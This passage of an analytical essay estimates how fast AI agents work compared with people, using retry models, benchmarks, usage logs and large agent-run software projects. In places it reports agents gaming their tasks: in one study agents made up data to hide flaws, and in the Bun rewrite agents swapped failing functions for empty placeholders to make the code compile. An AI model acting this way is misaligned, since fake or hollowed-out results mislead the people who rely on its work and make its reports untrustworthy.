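With k = 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton got values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. METR's ratio of 4 to 6 between the horizons corresponds to a k between 0.63 and 0.82, which is within Hamilton's range for the best models. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis.

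The Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that each was the better fit for seven models. But these curves give very different numbers of retries from the half-life model once a task is well beyond the horizon:

| Task length | Half-life model | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 1.2 attempts | 1.4 | 1.2 |
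| The horizon | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 times the horizon | 8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 times the horizon | 1,024 | 16 | 11 |

Retrying a task ten times as long as the agent's time horizon is impractical under the half-life model, but under either of the other models, a patient user with an easy way to check the results could get it done.

*On economics of A(S)I agents* points out that if the failure rate falls during a task, each new attempt starts again in the early phase, where failure is most likely. It would therefore be better to save the progress of an agent that has got through the first hour and resume from there than to start again.

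The failure rate may not actually fall during a task, though. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this can't be determined from METR's success curves, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall success rate on one-hour tasks is 72%. A single half-life that fits this figure would predict 26% on four-hour tasks and 4% on ten-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 41% and 25%, so the failure rate seems to fall with length even though it is constant within each task.

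Repeated runs of the same task contain more information because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates point to a rising rate. In the newer data, the result depends on the source of the human times, and none of the ten strongest models shows a clear rise when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people on. Zhao relies on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, so it is still an open question how the failure rate changes during a task.

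### When retries fail together

Both the retry formula and the number of attempts assume that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the last one, whatever happened before, which is often false. Nguyen and Fithian, whose result Zhao cites, found that all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of how often four runs of the same task all succeed. The task length at which this happens half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would be four times shorter if runs were independent and had a single half-life. Successes and failures therefore cluster more than this simple model predicts.

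Runs probably agree largely because some tasks suit a model and others don't, as METR found with GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours. Faults in the testing system, such as a broken server shared by runs launched together, could also cause some of the agreement. Zhao found no clear sign that runs from the same batch agreed more than runs from different batches, but the test would probably have missed a small effect.

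To see what this does to retries, suppose an agent gets up to five attempts at each of 12 tasks, and its average success rate is 50%:

| | Every task has a 50% chance | Four always succeed, four never do, four have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected tasks solved | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| Expected attempts | 23 | 32 |
| Attempts per solved task | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In the second case, 20 of the 32 attempts go to tasks the agent can't do. The run time per solved task doubles, although the average success rate is the same.

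The GDPval ratio for one attempt is therefore more reliable than the ratio for repeated attempts. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and never on the rest, one attempt would still give 1.12, but further attempts would only waste time, so the expert would never reach 1.39. In practice, though, an expert can explain what was wrong with the first attempt, which makes the second more likely to succeed.

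#### Long failures

The formulas also use one average run time for successes and failures. If a success takes S minutes and a failure takes F, the expected run time is S + F × (1 − w) / w, because there are (1 − w) / w failures on average before the first success. Suppose the agent in the tax bug example succeeds half the time and takes 20 minutes when it does. If its failures also take 20 minutes, the expected run time is 40 minutes and the speed ratio is 4.5. If it gets stuck when it fails and runs until a two-hour limit, the expected run time is 140 minutes and the ratio is 1.3. If it gives up after five minutes, the expected run time is 25 minutes and the ratio is 7.2.

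A less successful agent can also be slower. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long agents take to complete tasks on a computer using its screen, mouse and keyboard. Raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning setting from lowest to medium cut its time per task from 492 to 268 seconds and raised its average score from 33.6% to 57.6%. At the lowest setting, it wrote less text but repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to fill in a spreadsheet with keyboard shortcuts.

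#### Unreliable checkers

If a checker sometimes accepts bad work, a larger share of the accepted results will be wrong on harder tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds on one attempt in eight, and the checker accepts all good work and 10% of bad work. The checker then accepts 12.5% + 8.75% = 21.25% of attempts, so the agent stops after 4.7 attempts on average instead of 8, but 41% of the accepted results are wrong. At a success rate of 50%, only 9% would be wrong.

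Human checkers aren't very reliable either. GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, even though they spent over an hour on each comparison. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time and is much cheaper, but using it for retries would mean accepting whatever mistakes it tends to miss.

### Speed ratios from other tests

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents mostly wrote programs, even for visual design, where people used on-screen tools. The agents' work was worse, and they often hid the problems by making up data. An agent can finish quickly by inventing figures it was supposed to look up, and an expert may need a long time to notice.

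*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives human times for computer-use tasks that can be compared with the agent speeds Aggarwal and colleagues measured. The median task takes a person about two minutes in the original OSWorld benchmark and a skilled person about 1.6 hours in the new version. The ratios from this comparison are rough because they divide a human median by an agent's average, and because Aggarwal and colleagues ran only a selection of the tasks.

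| Test | Agent | Human time | Agent time | Ratio | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | GPT-5 | 6.7 hours | 4.5 minutes | 90 | 39.0% success rate |
| GDPval | GPT-5.2 | 6.7 hours | Up to 37 minutes | Over 11 | 70.9% wins or ties |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1.6 hours | 15 minutes | 6.3 | 75.0% average score |
| OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 hours | 40 minutes | 2.4 | 72.6% score |
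| OSWorld | GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 2 minutes | 90 seconds | 1.3 | 90.8% average score |
| OSWorld | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low reasoning | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 0.2 | 33.6% average score |

Gemini's Pokémon runs were slower still, with ratios below 0.1. From these runs to GDPval, the ratios span a factor of more than a thousand.

The way the agent acts explains a lot of this. In GDPval, a model can read the files, write a program and produce a finished document in a few steps. In OSWorld, it has to look at a screenshot, click, and look again. After each action, 2 to 3 seconds usually pass before the model sees the result, and it may need many actions for something a person does in one quick movement. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) worked out the best sequence of actions for all 369 OSWorld tasks and found that even the best of 16 agents needed significantly more steps. The agents spent their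 time mainly on model calls for planning and for judging their own progress.

A faster connection to the computer doesn't necessarily help. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay after each action to under 30 milliseconds, but GPT-6 Astra then spent more time waiting and took more steps. In one case, it opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot taken before the window appeared. It requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

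Agents also seem to have a larger speed advantage over people on longer tasks. From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0, the median human time grows 48-fold, while Astra's time grows about tenfold, although the two Astra rows use different reasoning settings. Long tasks probably involve more reading and writing, which models do much faster than people, and relatively less clicking.

The scores in the last column overstate performance on the longer tasks because they include partial credit. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. If Astra completed half of its tasks and had to repeat the others, its ratio of 6.3 would fall to about 3, even if the attempts were independent and no one reviewed the work.

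RE-Bench, METR's 2024 research-engineering benchmark, gives people and agents the same amount of time and compares their scores, rather than calculating a speed ratio. An agent with eight hours can make one long run or 16 half-hour runs and keep the best result. If each short run has a 10% chance of an excellent result, 16 independent runs have an 81% chance of producing at least one. Repeated short runs help agents on problems where a good solution fits into half an hour and a program can score it, but they help much less on problems where the work in the eighth hour depends on what the agent learned in the first seven.

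Even for one model on one benchmark, the speed ratio depends on the setup. GPT-6 Astra took 15 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues and about 40 minutes in OpenAI's simulation, with similar scores. An hour of Astra's run time would convert to 6.3 hours of human work using the first ratio and 2.4 hours using the second.

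## Converting real usage into human hours

Usage logs record how long agents ran, but not how long a person would take to do the same work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. At Astra's two speed ratios on OSWorld 2.0, those six hours would equal 38 or 14 hours of human work, but there is no particular reason to expect either ratio to hold for Anthropic's agents.

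A language model can also use the transcript of a session, rather than the agent's run time, to estimate how many hours a skilled person would have needed to do the work alone. The estimate is in the same unit as METR's time horizon, and dividing it by the agent's run time gives a speed ratio for the work people actually give to agents. The weakness of this method is that the estimate is a model's guess.

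### 100,000 conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied this method to 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat product. For each, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need, assuming they had the right skills, background information and tools. In response to a second prompt, it estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including time reading replies, thinking and trying out suggestions. The estimated professional time averaged about 1.4 hours, and the average time saving was about 80%.

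A saving can be turned into a ratio:

time savings factor = time without AI / time with AI = 1 / (1 − share of time saved)

Saving 80% of the time on a task means finishing it 5 times as fast. At the extreme, Claude estimated that curriculum planning would take 4.5 hours, and users finished it in 11 minutes, about 25 times as fast. Users saved only 20% of the time when checking diagnostic images, which made them 1.25 times as fast.

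The time savings factor divides by the user's time instead of the agent's, so it differs from a speed ratio. Suppose the engineer with the tax bug spends two minutes writing the request, does other work while the agent runs for 20 minutes, and then reads the changes for 30 minutes. The speed ratio is still 180 / 20 = 9, but the time savings factor is 180 / 32 = 5.6. If the engineer watches the agent run, the factor falls to 180 / 52 = 3.5.

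Claude can't see what users do after a conversation ends, so it would probably miss most of that half hour of reading. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, such as 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that some found a loss. Even a 56% saving makes the work only 2.3 times as fast, although some of those trials tested older models.

### Checking the estimates against a clock

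To test Claude's estimates, Anthropic used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had estimated how long each task would take and then tracked the actual time. Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
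| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic's conclusion that Claude is only slightly worse than the developers is fair for ranking tasks by length, but less so for estimating the lengths themselves. Squaring the correlations in the last column shows that the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in logarithmic task times, while Claude's account for 21%.

A correlation also can't reveal a constant error, since both of Claude's correlations would stay the same if it doubled every estimate. Anthropic also tested reworded prompts and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, but all the versions could share the same error.

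Claude's estimates were too long for short tasks, too short for long ones, and too long overall. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found similar problems when they asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate human times from task descriptions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that people had sorted into four duration bands, the estimates covered too narrow a range to separate the longer bands. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Cybench's human times record the first solution to each challenge, and a typical expert would take longer, so some of the overestimate may be justified.

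Compressed estimates distort growth rates as well as lengths. Suppose a model's estimate, in hours, is the square root of twice the true time:

| True human time | Model's estimate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 32 hours | 8 hours |

If the length of the tasks people give to agents rose from 8 hours to 32, it would have doubled twice, but the estimates would show only one doubling, so the doubling time would look twice as long as it is. A constant error in the human times would not change METR's growth rates, but the error in these estimates would distort the growth rate.

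Liu and colleagues instead infer how long a task takes people from which AI models succeed at it. They first estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results, then convert difficulty into time using METR's tasks, for which human times are known. On Cybench, 92.3% of their estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded time. The method needs many models to attempt the same task, so it works for benchmarks but not for a one-off request in a transcript.

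#### Whose time is the model estimating?

Models also seem to confuse human time with their own. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long they would take on short tasks. The median answer from frontier models was four to six times too long, with estimates of tens of seconds or minutes for responses that took a few seconds. This is probably because models learned about durations from people's descriptions of human work.

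Agents doing longer tasks have the same bias. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had three agents forecast their run times on 222 tasks and then timed the runs. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual run time, GPT-6 Astra's were 1.4 times, and Claude Fable 5.1's were 1.3 times. In a preliminary study, Sol estimated that a skilled professional would take about three times as long as Sol itself, and Claude Fable 5 estimated about four times as long as itself.

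Dividing Sol's estimate of human time by its forecast of its own run time would give a speed ratio of about 3. But if Sol takes a third of the time it forecasts, and its human estimates are right, the ratio is about 9. The 9 is rough because the two findings come from different sets of tasks, but the gap is a good reason to measure run times instead of using Sol's forecasts.

Models can estimate elapsed time fairly well when they can see timestamps. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol how long a finished run had taken, its typical error was 7% with timestamps and more than fivefold without them. Anthropic had Claude estimate the user's time in minutes from factors such as realistic typing and reading speeds, which is probably an unreliable method.

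### A 50% point from everyday use

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, used nearly the same prompts on a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from Anthropic's API, all from one week in November 2025. Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded. Plotting success against estimated human time gave something resembling a time horizon.

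| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time, estimated | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time with Claude, estimated | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Success rate, as judged by Claude | 67% | 49% |
| Human time at which success falls to 50% | About 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of these conversations, was about two hours. The horizon in everyday use therefore seems nearly twice as long on the API and more than nine times as long on Claude.ai.

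The average human time of 3.1 hours is more than twice the 1.4 hours that Anthropic reported two months earlier. One likely reason is that the earlier analysis took the median for each kind of task before averaging, which reduces the influence of very long tasks. The estimated time with Claude hardly varies by subject. It averages 15.8 minutes for software development and 14.7 minutes for personal planning, while the estimated human time averages 3.3 hours and 1.8 hours, respectively. The difference in speedup between these two subjects therefore comes almost entirely from the human estimate, which is harder to check.

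#### People choose what they bring

METR gives every model the same tasks, but Claude's users bring tasks they expect it to manage. Suppose a model can do 20 out of 100 ten-hour jobs. METR would report a success rate of 20%. Users who are good at guessing which jobs it can do might bring all 20 of those and only 20 of the other 80, and the success rate in the logs would be 50%. The model would appear to have a ten-hour horizon because users left out most of the jobs it would fail.

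Selection can also hide progress. Appel and colleagues warn that more capable models might show no improvement in success rate on their chart, because people may bring them harder versions of the same kinds of task.

#### People help along the way

Users on Claude.ai can correct Claude after each turn of a conversation, which can have many turns. A 19-hour job might consist of ten steps of about two hours each, with a person checking each step before asking for the next. As with retries, checking in stages makes long tasks much easier to complete, and here the user also supplies the plan. The 19-hour figure therefore measures what Claude and the user did together rather than what Claude can do alone.

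API records have the opposite problem, because each is a single prompt and response that may come from the middle of a longer exchange. If a response fails and a second attempt succeeds, the two count as separate records. The prompt may also contain the conversation so far, so Claude could credit one response with work from earlier ones. Anthropic (2026) notes in the index's March edition that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the index labels as separate tasks.

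#### A nearly flat line

Success on the API falls only from about 60% for tasks of under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. An agent with a 3.5-hour horizon and the slope from the earlier worked example (β = 0.7) would fall from 88% at 30 minutes to 37% at six hours. Errors in the estimated times make the observed decline shallower by mixing short tasks with long ones. Grouping has the same effect, because each data point averages a whole kind of task from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does. For example, modifying software to correct errors is one kind of task, but it can take five minutes or a week.

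When a line is nearly flat, small errors can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50%. The API line falls by about three percentage points per hour of human time. If Claude overestimates success by five points, the true crossing is at 1.8 hours, close to METR's figure, instead of 3.5. For Claude.ai, a line from the average conversation to the 19-hour crossing falls by about one point per hour, so the same error would move the crossing to about 14 hours. Appel and colleagues got the 19-hour figure by extending the line beyond their data, so hardly any evidence supports it.

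An error of five points is plausible. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's verdicts with a human researcher's on only a small set of transcripts, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. They vouch for the direction of these measures but not their exact values. Anthropic later found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about four points higher than newer users, after controlling for task, model, language and country. By the same arithmetic, a change in who uses Claude could move the Claude.ai crossing by nearly four hours.

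The task length at which API success crosses 50% also depends on how the tasks are weighted. A straight line fitted to individual records must pass through their average, which is 1.7 hours and 49% success. If longer tasks succeed less often, that line would cross 50% at less than 1.7 hours. The published line crosses at 3.5 hours, presumably because it gives rare kinds of task as much weight as common ones.

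In its summary of the January results, Anthropic (2026) compares the 3.5 and 19 hours with METR's two hours and attributes the differences mainly to selection and to users breaking up their tasks. It also describes METR's measure as how long models can work, which is the usual misreading. The June edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) adds measures of tokens and of what each conversation produces, but its main text gives no newer 50% point. By then long agentic sessions had become common, and a chart based on chats from November 2025 describes them poorly.

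### Seven people at METR

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used the same idea on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions and kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output, counting failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents as zero.

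METR used timestamps to estimate the user's time. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the user typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the user worked in several sessions during it.

The time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for variation from day to day. People who ran more agents at once had higher factors. The last column below shows each person's factor divided by their average number of agents, including subagents.

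| Person | Agents running at once | Time savings factor | Factor per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.74 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| B | 1.57 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| C | 1.48 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| D | 1.25 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| E | 1.29 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| F | 1.38 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| G | 1.07 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Person A saved 5.5 times as much as person G by the original measure, but only about twice as much per agent. The last column gives a rough speed ratio, which assumes that agents ran only while the person was typing messages. A's agents sometimes ran alone for one to three hours or more, so the true ratio is probably lower. All seven values are below the break-even ratio of 7 for Anthropic's 42-minute turns, but they are averages over many kinds of sessions, and the ratio may be different for the longest turns.

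METR can't tell whether running more agents caused the savings. A person with many simple, separate tasks can run more agents at once, and might have saved a lot of time anyway. One of A's techniques repeatedly gives an agent the same prompt until the job is finished, which can increase the number of running agents without adding any work.

#### Why it's an upper bound

METR calls its factors a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. The estimates of human time are probably too long. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also processed each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone started again in a new session. The staff are also specialists who would be faster at their work than a typical experienced engineer.

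METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, and usually longer. The correlation between the logarithms was 0.83, much higher than Claude's 0.46 on software tasks. GPT-5 had far more information, but it was predicting people's estimates rather than recorded times, as Claude was. Even the developers in Anthropic's test, who knew their own projects, made estimates that had a correlation of only 0.67 with recorded times.

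Several of the staff also estimated their own savings at the end of the day, and all their estimates were lower than the factor from the transcripts. Person A's total is a reason for some scepticism. A used Claude Code for about 11.3 hours on each of 26 days, which, at a factor of 11.6, comes to about 130 hours of human work a day, or more than three working weeks.

Even if a factor is accurate, it applies only to the work people did with Claude Code. In an example from METR, a researcher spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where the agent makes no difference. Without the agent, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the overall factor is 20 / 8 = 2.5.

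### Work nobody would have done by hand

The estimates also include work that people would not have done without AI. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks", meaning they would take a person a long time but aren't worth much. In its validation sample, one person would not have done 3.5 of 8 code changes without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated human time. METR also cites an Anthropic survey in which staff said the same of 27% of their Claude-assisted work.

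Suppose somebody spends two hours with an agent on work that would have taken ten hours by hand. The time savings factor is 5. If 47% of the work is optional, the agent replaced 5.3 hours of work the person would otherwise have done, for a factor of about 2.7. The true benefit is somewhere between the two, because an optional tool or an extra test usually has some value.

This is a strong objection to using the estimates to measure productivity, but it matters much less for measuring what agents can do. If an agent builds a working tool that would take an engineer six hours, it has done six hours of human work, whether or not anyone needed the tool. The objection matters again when someone compares capability with use, because a company could double the human hours in its logs by asking for more optional extras, without trusting its agents with anything more important.

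It can also be unclear how much of the output to count. An agent may write a 20-page design document where an engineer would have drawn a diagram and started coding. METR told GPT-5 to count the time to arrive at the design, but not to write the document. The prompts in Anthropic's 2025 study contain questions about "the tasks done by the Assistant" but no such instruction.

The estimates also differ from METR's time horizons in whose time they measure, because both transcript methods estimate the time for someone who already has the background that METR's contractors lack. For the tax bug, an accurate transcript estimate would be 45 minutes, a quarter of the contractor's time. This difference lowers the estimates relative to METR's, whereas the models tend to overestimate, and nobody has measured whether the two errors cancel out.

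### From one transcript to a speed ratio

The transcript with the highest time savings factor in METR's study, 196, shows how the conversion works. Person A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 knowledge-graph tools, which store facts as networks of linked items, against a written specification. GPT-5 estimated that this would take a person 785 minutes, or about 13 hours.

Dividing 785 by 196 gives 4 minutes of the user's time. The figure is low because, for single transcripts, each ten-minute window is split equally among the sessions the user was using. If A sent the two messages in separate windows and was using five sessions in each, this session would get two minutes from each window.

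Calculating a speed ratio also requires the agent's run time, which METR doesn't give for this transcript. The table uses an assumed run time of 60 minutes. It shows the ratio if GPT-5's estimate is right, and if it is wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

| | Estimate three times too long | Estimate correct | Estimate three times too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-expert duration | 4.4 hours | 13.1 hours | 39.3 hours |
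| Speed ratio (60-minute run) | 4.4 | 13 | 39 |
| Time savings factor (4 minutes of attention) | 65 | 196 | 589 |

Values in the left half of this range are more likely than those in the right, because GPT-5's estimates were usually longer than the human ones. The time savings factor also leaves out any reading that A did without typing a message. If A spent three minutes reading the results for each tool, the reading would take 69 minutes and cut the factor from 196 to 11, while the speed ratio would stay at 13.

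The agent completed 23 separate jobs of about 34 minutes each, not a single 13-hour task in METR's sense. A person working by hand might have picked only the five most promising tools and finished in under three hours.

Averaging over many transcripts largely cancels out the random errors. If single estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 2.5, the average over 100 transcripts will usually be within 20% of the right answer, apart from any bias the estimates share. Measuring that bias requires timing people doing the work. Experts could redo a random sample of 50 tasks from the logs, without AI and without seeing the agent's answer. At an average of 3.1 hours per task, this would take about four working weeks and measure the average bias to within about 30%.

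## Many agents at once: a compiler, a code rewrite and a formal proof

In a project that Anthropic described in February 2026, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents' combined working time could have been up to 32 weeks. Nicholas Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the project took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux operating system.

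### Counting agent-hours

Agent-hours are the run times of all the agents on a project added together. Carlini doesn't report them, but the size of the team sets a ceiling:

ceiling = agents × days × 24 = 16 × 14 × 24 = 5,376 agent-hours

The agents may have been active for much less time than that. At the 47 tokens per second that Zhu and colleagues measured for Claude, writing 140 million tokens takes 827 hours, or 15% of the ceiling. If tools took up 60% of the active time, as in the *TraceLab* logs, the total would be about 2,100 agent-hours. Agents would have been idle or not running for the remaining 3,300.

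Agents also made little progress in some of their active hours. Each session began in a fresh environment with no memory of the project, so the agent first had to work out what the others had done. Left alone, agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them.

The biggest waste came when the agents tried to compile the core of Linux. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. A day like this would add 384 agent-hours to the total but produce at most the progress one agent could make in 24 hours. Carlini solved the problem by compiling most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

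Carlini describes the agents as working without active human intervention, and no one approved their actions as they worked. But he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and he changed these when the agents got stuck or started breaking working features, so the two weeks weren't a single unsupervised run.

He doesn't estimate how long a person would have needed, but he says $20,000 is a fraction of what writing the compiler himself would have cost. Assuming $100 an hour, that implies well over 200 hours of work. Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, that compares the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might produce. Neither remark is precise enough to calculate a speed ratio.

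### Bun: 33 times as fast, or a third as fast

Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all of it into another language, Rust, in 11 days in May. Up to 64 agents worked at once. They wrote 690 million tokens, and the job would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.

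He thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. With METR's 2,000-hour working year, that comes to 6,000 hours of human work, which can be compared with the agents' time in several ways:

| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 365 days / 11 days | 33 |
| Human working hours per elapsed hour | 6,000 / 264 | 23 |
| Human working hours per hour of token generation | 6,000 / 4,078 | 1.5 |
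| Human working hours per agent-hour, at the ceiling | 6,000 / 16,896 | 0.36 |

The ceiling in the last row assumes that 64 agents ran for all 11 days. The row above it counts only the time needed to write the tokens, again at 47 per second, although the model Sumner used may have been faster or slower. If his estimate is right, each agent worked at somewhere between one-third and one and a half times a person's speed. The project finished quickly because so many agents worked in parallel.

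That is slow for agents, which are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. One reason is that most of the agents weren't writing the translation. For each piece of work, one agent made the change, two looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied their corrections. Sumner's estimate may also be too low. To finish in a year, each of the three engineers would have to translate 89 lines per working hour, including time spent on testing and repairs.

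The agents were also much busier at some times than at others. Sumner writes that 64 of them ran for 11 days, but elsewhere in his post he gives 64 as the peak, and the token count is equivalent to about 15 agents writing without a break. His hourly log shows that 3,806 of the 6,502 commits were made on 6 May and only 55 on 10 May. Commits are a poor measure of activity, since an agent waiting for a test makes none, but work did sometimes stop, because one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes and the machine crashed several times.

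Writing the code took little of the elapsed time. The agents added nearly 800,000 lines on 4 May, but none of the code worked yet. They then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, and after that hundreds of failing test files. The tests didn't pass on every system until 14 May.

The project's end date is also debatable. The 11 days cover the work until Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version. Claude Code began shipping with it on 17 June, 45 days after the start, and the official release had still not happened in early July. By then the team had fixed 19 errors that the rewrite had introduced. If Sumner's estimate of a year covers the work up to a finished release, dividing it by 11 days exaggerates the speedup.

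Sumner supervised the agents closely. He spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude before the work began, and for most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and corrected their instructions. At one point, when asked to get the code compiling, the agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions, and a few hours later the agents stopped doing this.

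### GitHub: nine times as long for less money

GitHub also used agents to translate the Copilot runtime, the software that runs its Copilot agent, into Rust (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). The runtime now has more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The translation took about 102 days and cost about $120,000 in tokens.

GitHub's project took nine times as long as Bun's and cost about a quarter less. Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much work the agents did here, because the two teams used different methods. Sumner replaced everything at once, while GitHub replaced one component at a time in the live product and kept releasing new versions throughout. InfoQ's *GitHub Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub did this through 128 sets of changes. Cost isn't an exact measure either, because the price of a token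 depends on the model.

The agents worked in parallel here too. For one component, Toub's main session started 15 others, each working on its own copy of the code (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). But the session count for one component isn't enough to calculate an upper limit for the whole project.

GitHub advertised the result as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other languages. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub spent about three weeks of his own time on it. That is a fifth of the elapsed time and excludes his colleagues' hours.

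### Person-years and calendar years

Toub estimates that the project would have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two" before agents. This gives a calendar time but not an amount of work, because he doesn't specify the size of the team:

| Team | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 6,000 hours | 12,000 hours |
| 5 people | 10,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
| 10 people | 20,000 hours | 40,000 hours |

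The agents made the project 3.6 to 7.2 times as fast in calendar time. Toub's three weeks come to about 120 hours, so if the team had five people, each hour he spent replaced 83 to 167 hours of human work. Both calculations use the same estimate, but reporting the second makes the gain look much larger.

Human projects had this ambiguity before agents did. According to Engineer's Codex, a core team of six engineers rebuilt Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks. That could be called a three-month project or 72 person-weeks, about a year and a half of work. The two numbers aren't interchangeable, because one engineer might need more than 72 weeks if they had to learn every part of the app, and 72 engineers would not finish in a week.

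Elapsed time can also change how much work there is to do. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical rewrite that a team expects to finish in nine months. Meanwhile, other engineers keep adding features to the old program, so after nine months about six months of work remain. If the old program keeps growing at the same rate, the next six months create another four months of work, and so on:

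9 + 6 + 4 + 2.7 + … = 9 / (1 − 2/3) = 27 months

This fits the article's warning that such a project can take more than two years. A team working 33 times as fast would finish the first nine months' worth of work in about eight days, then catch up with the features added in the meantime in about four more hours. Both teams start with the same program, but the slow team does three times as much work in total.

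Estimates of how long a rewrite would take people therefore depend on whether the old program changes during the work. Sumner assumes no new features or bug fixes for a year. GitHub's engineers kept adding to their program during the migration, so Toub's agents also had to translate code added after they started.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

On 4 September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. The agents had to formalize a proof, which means writing every step in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines.

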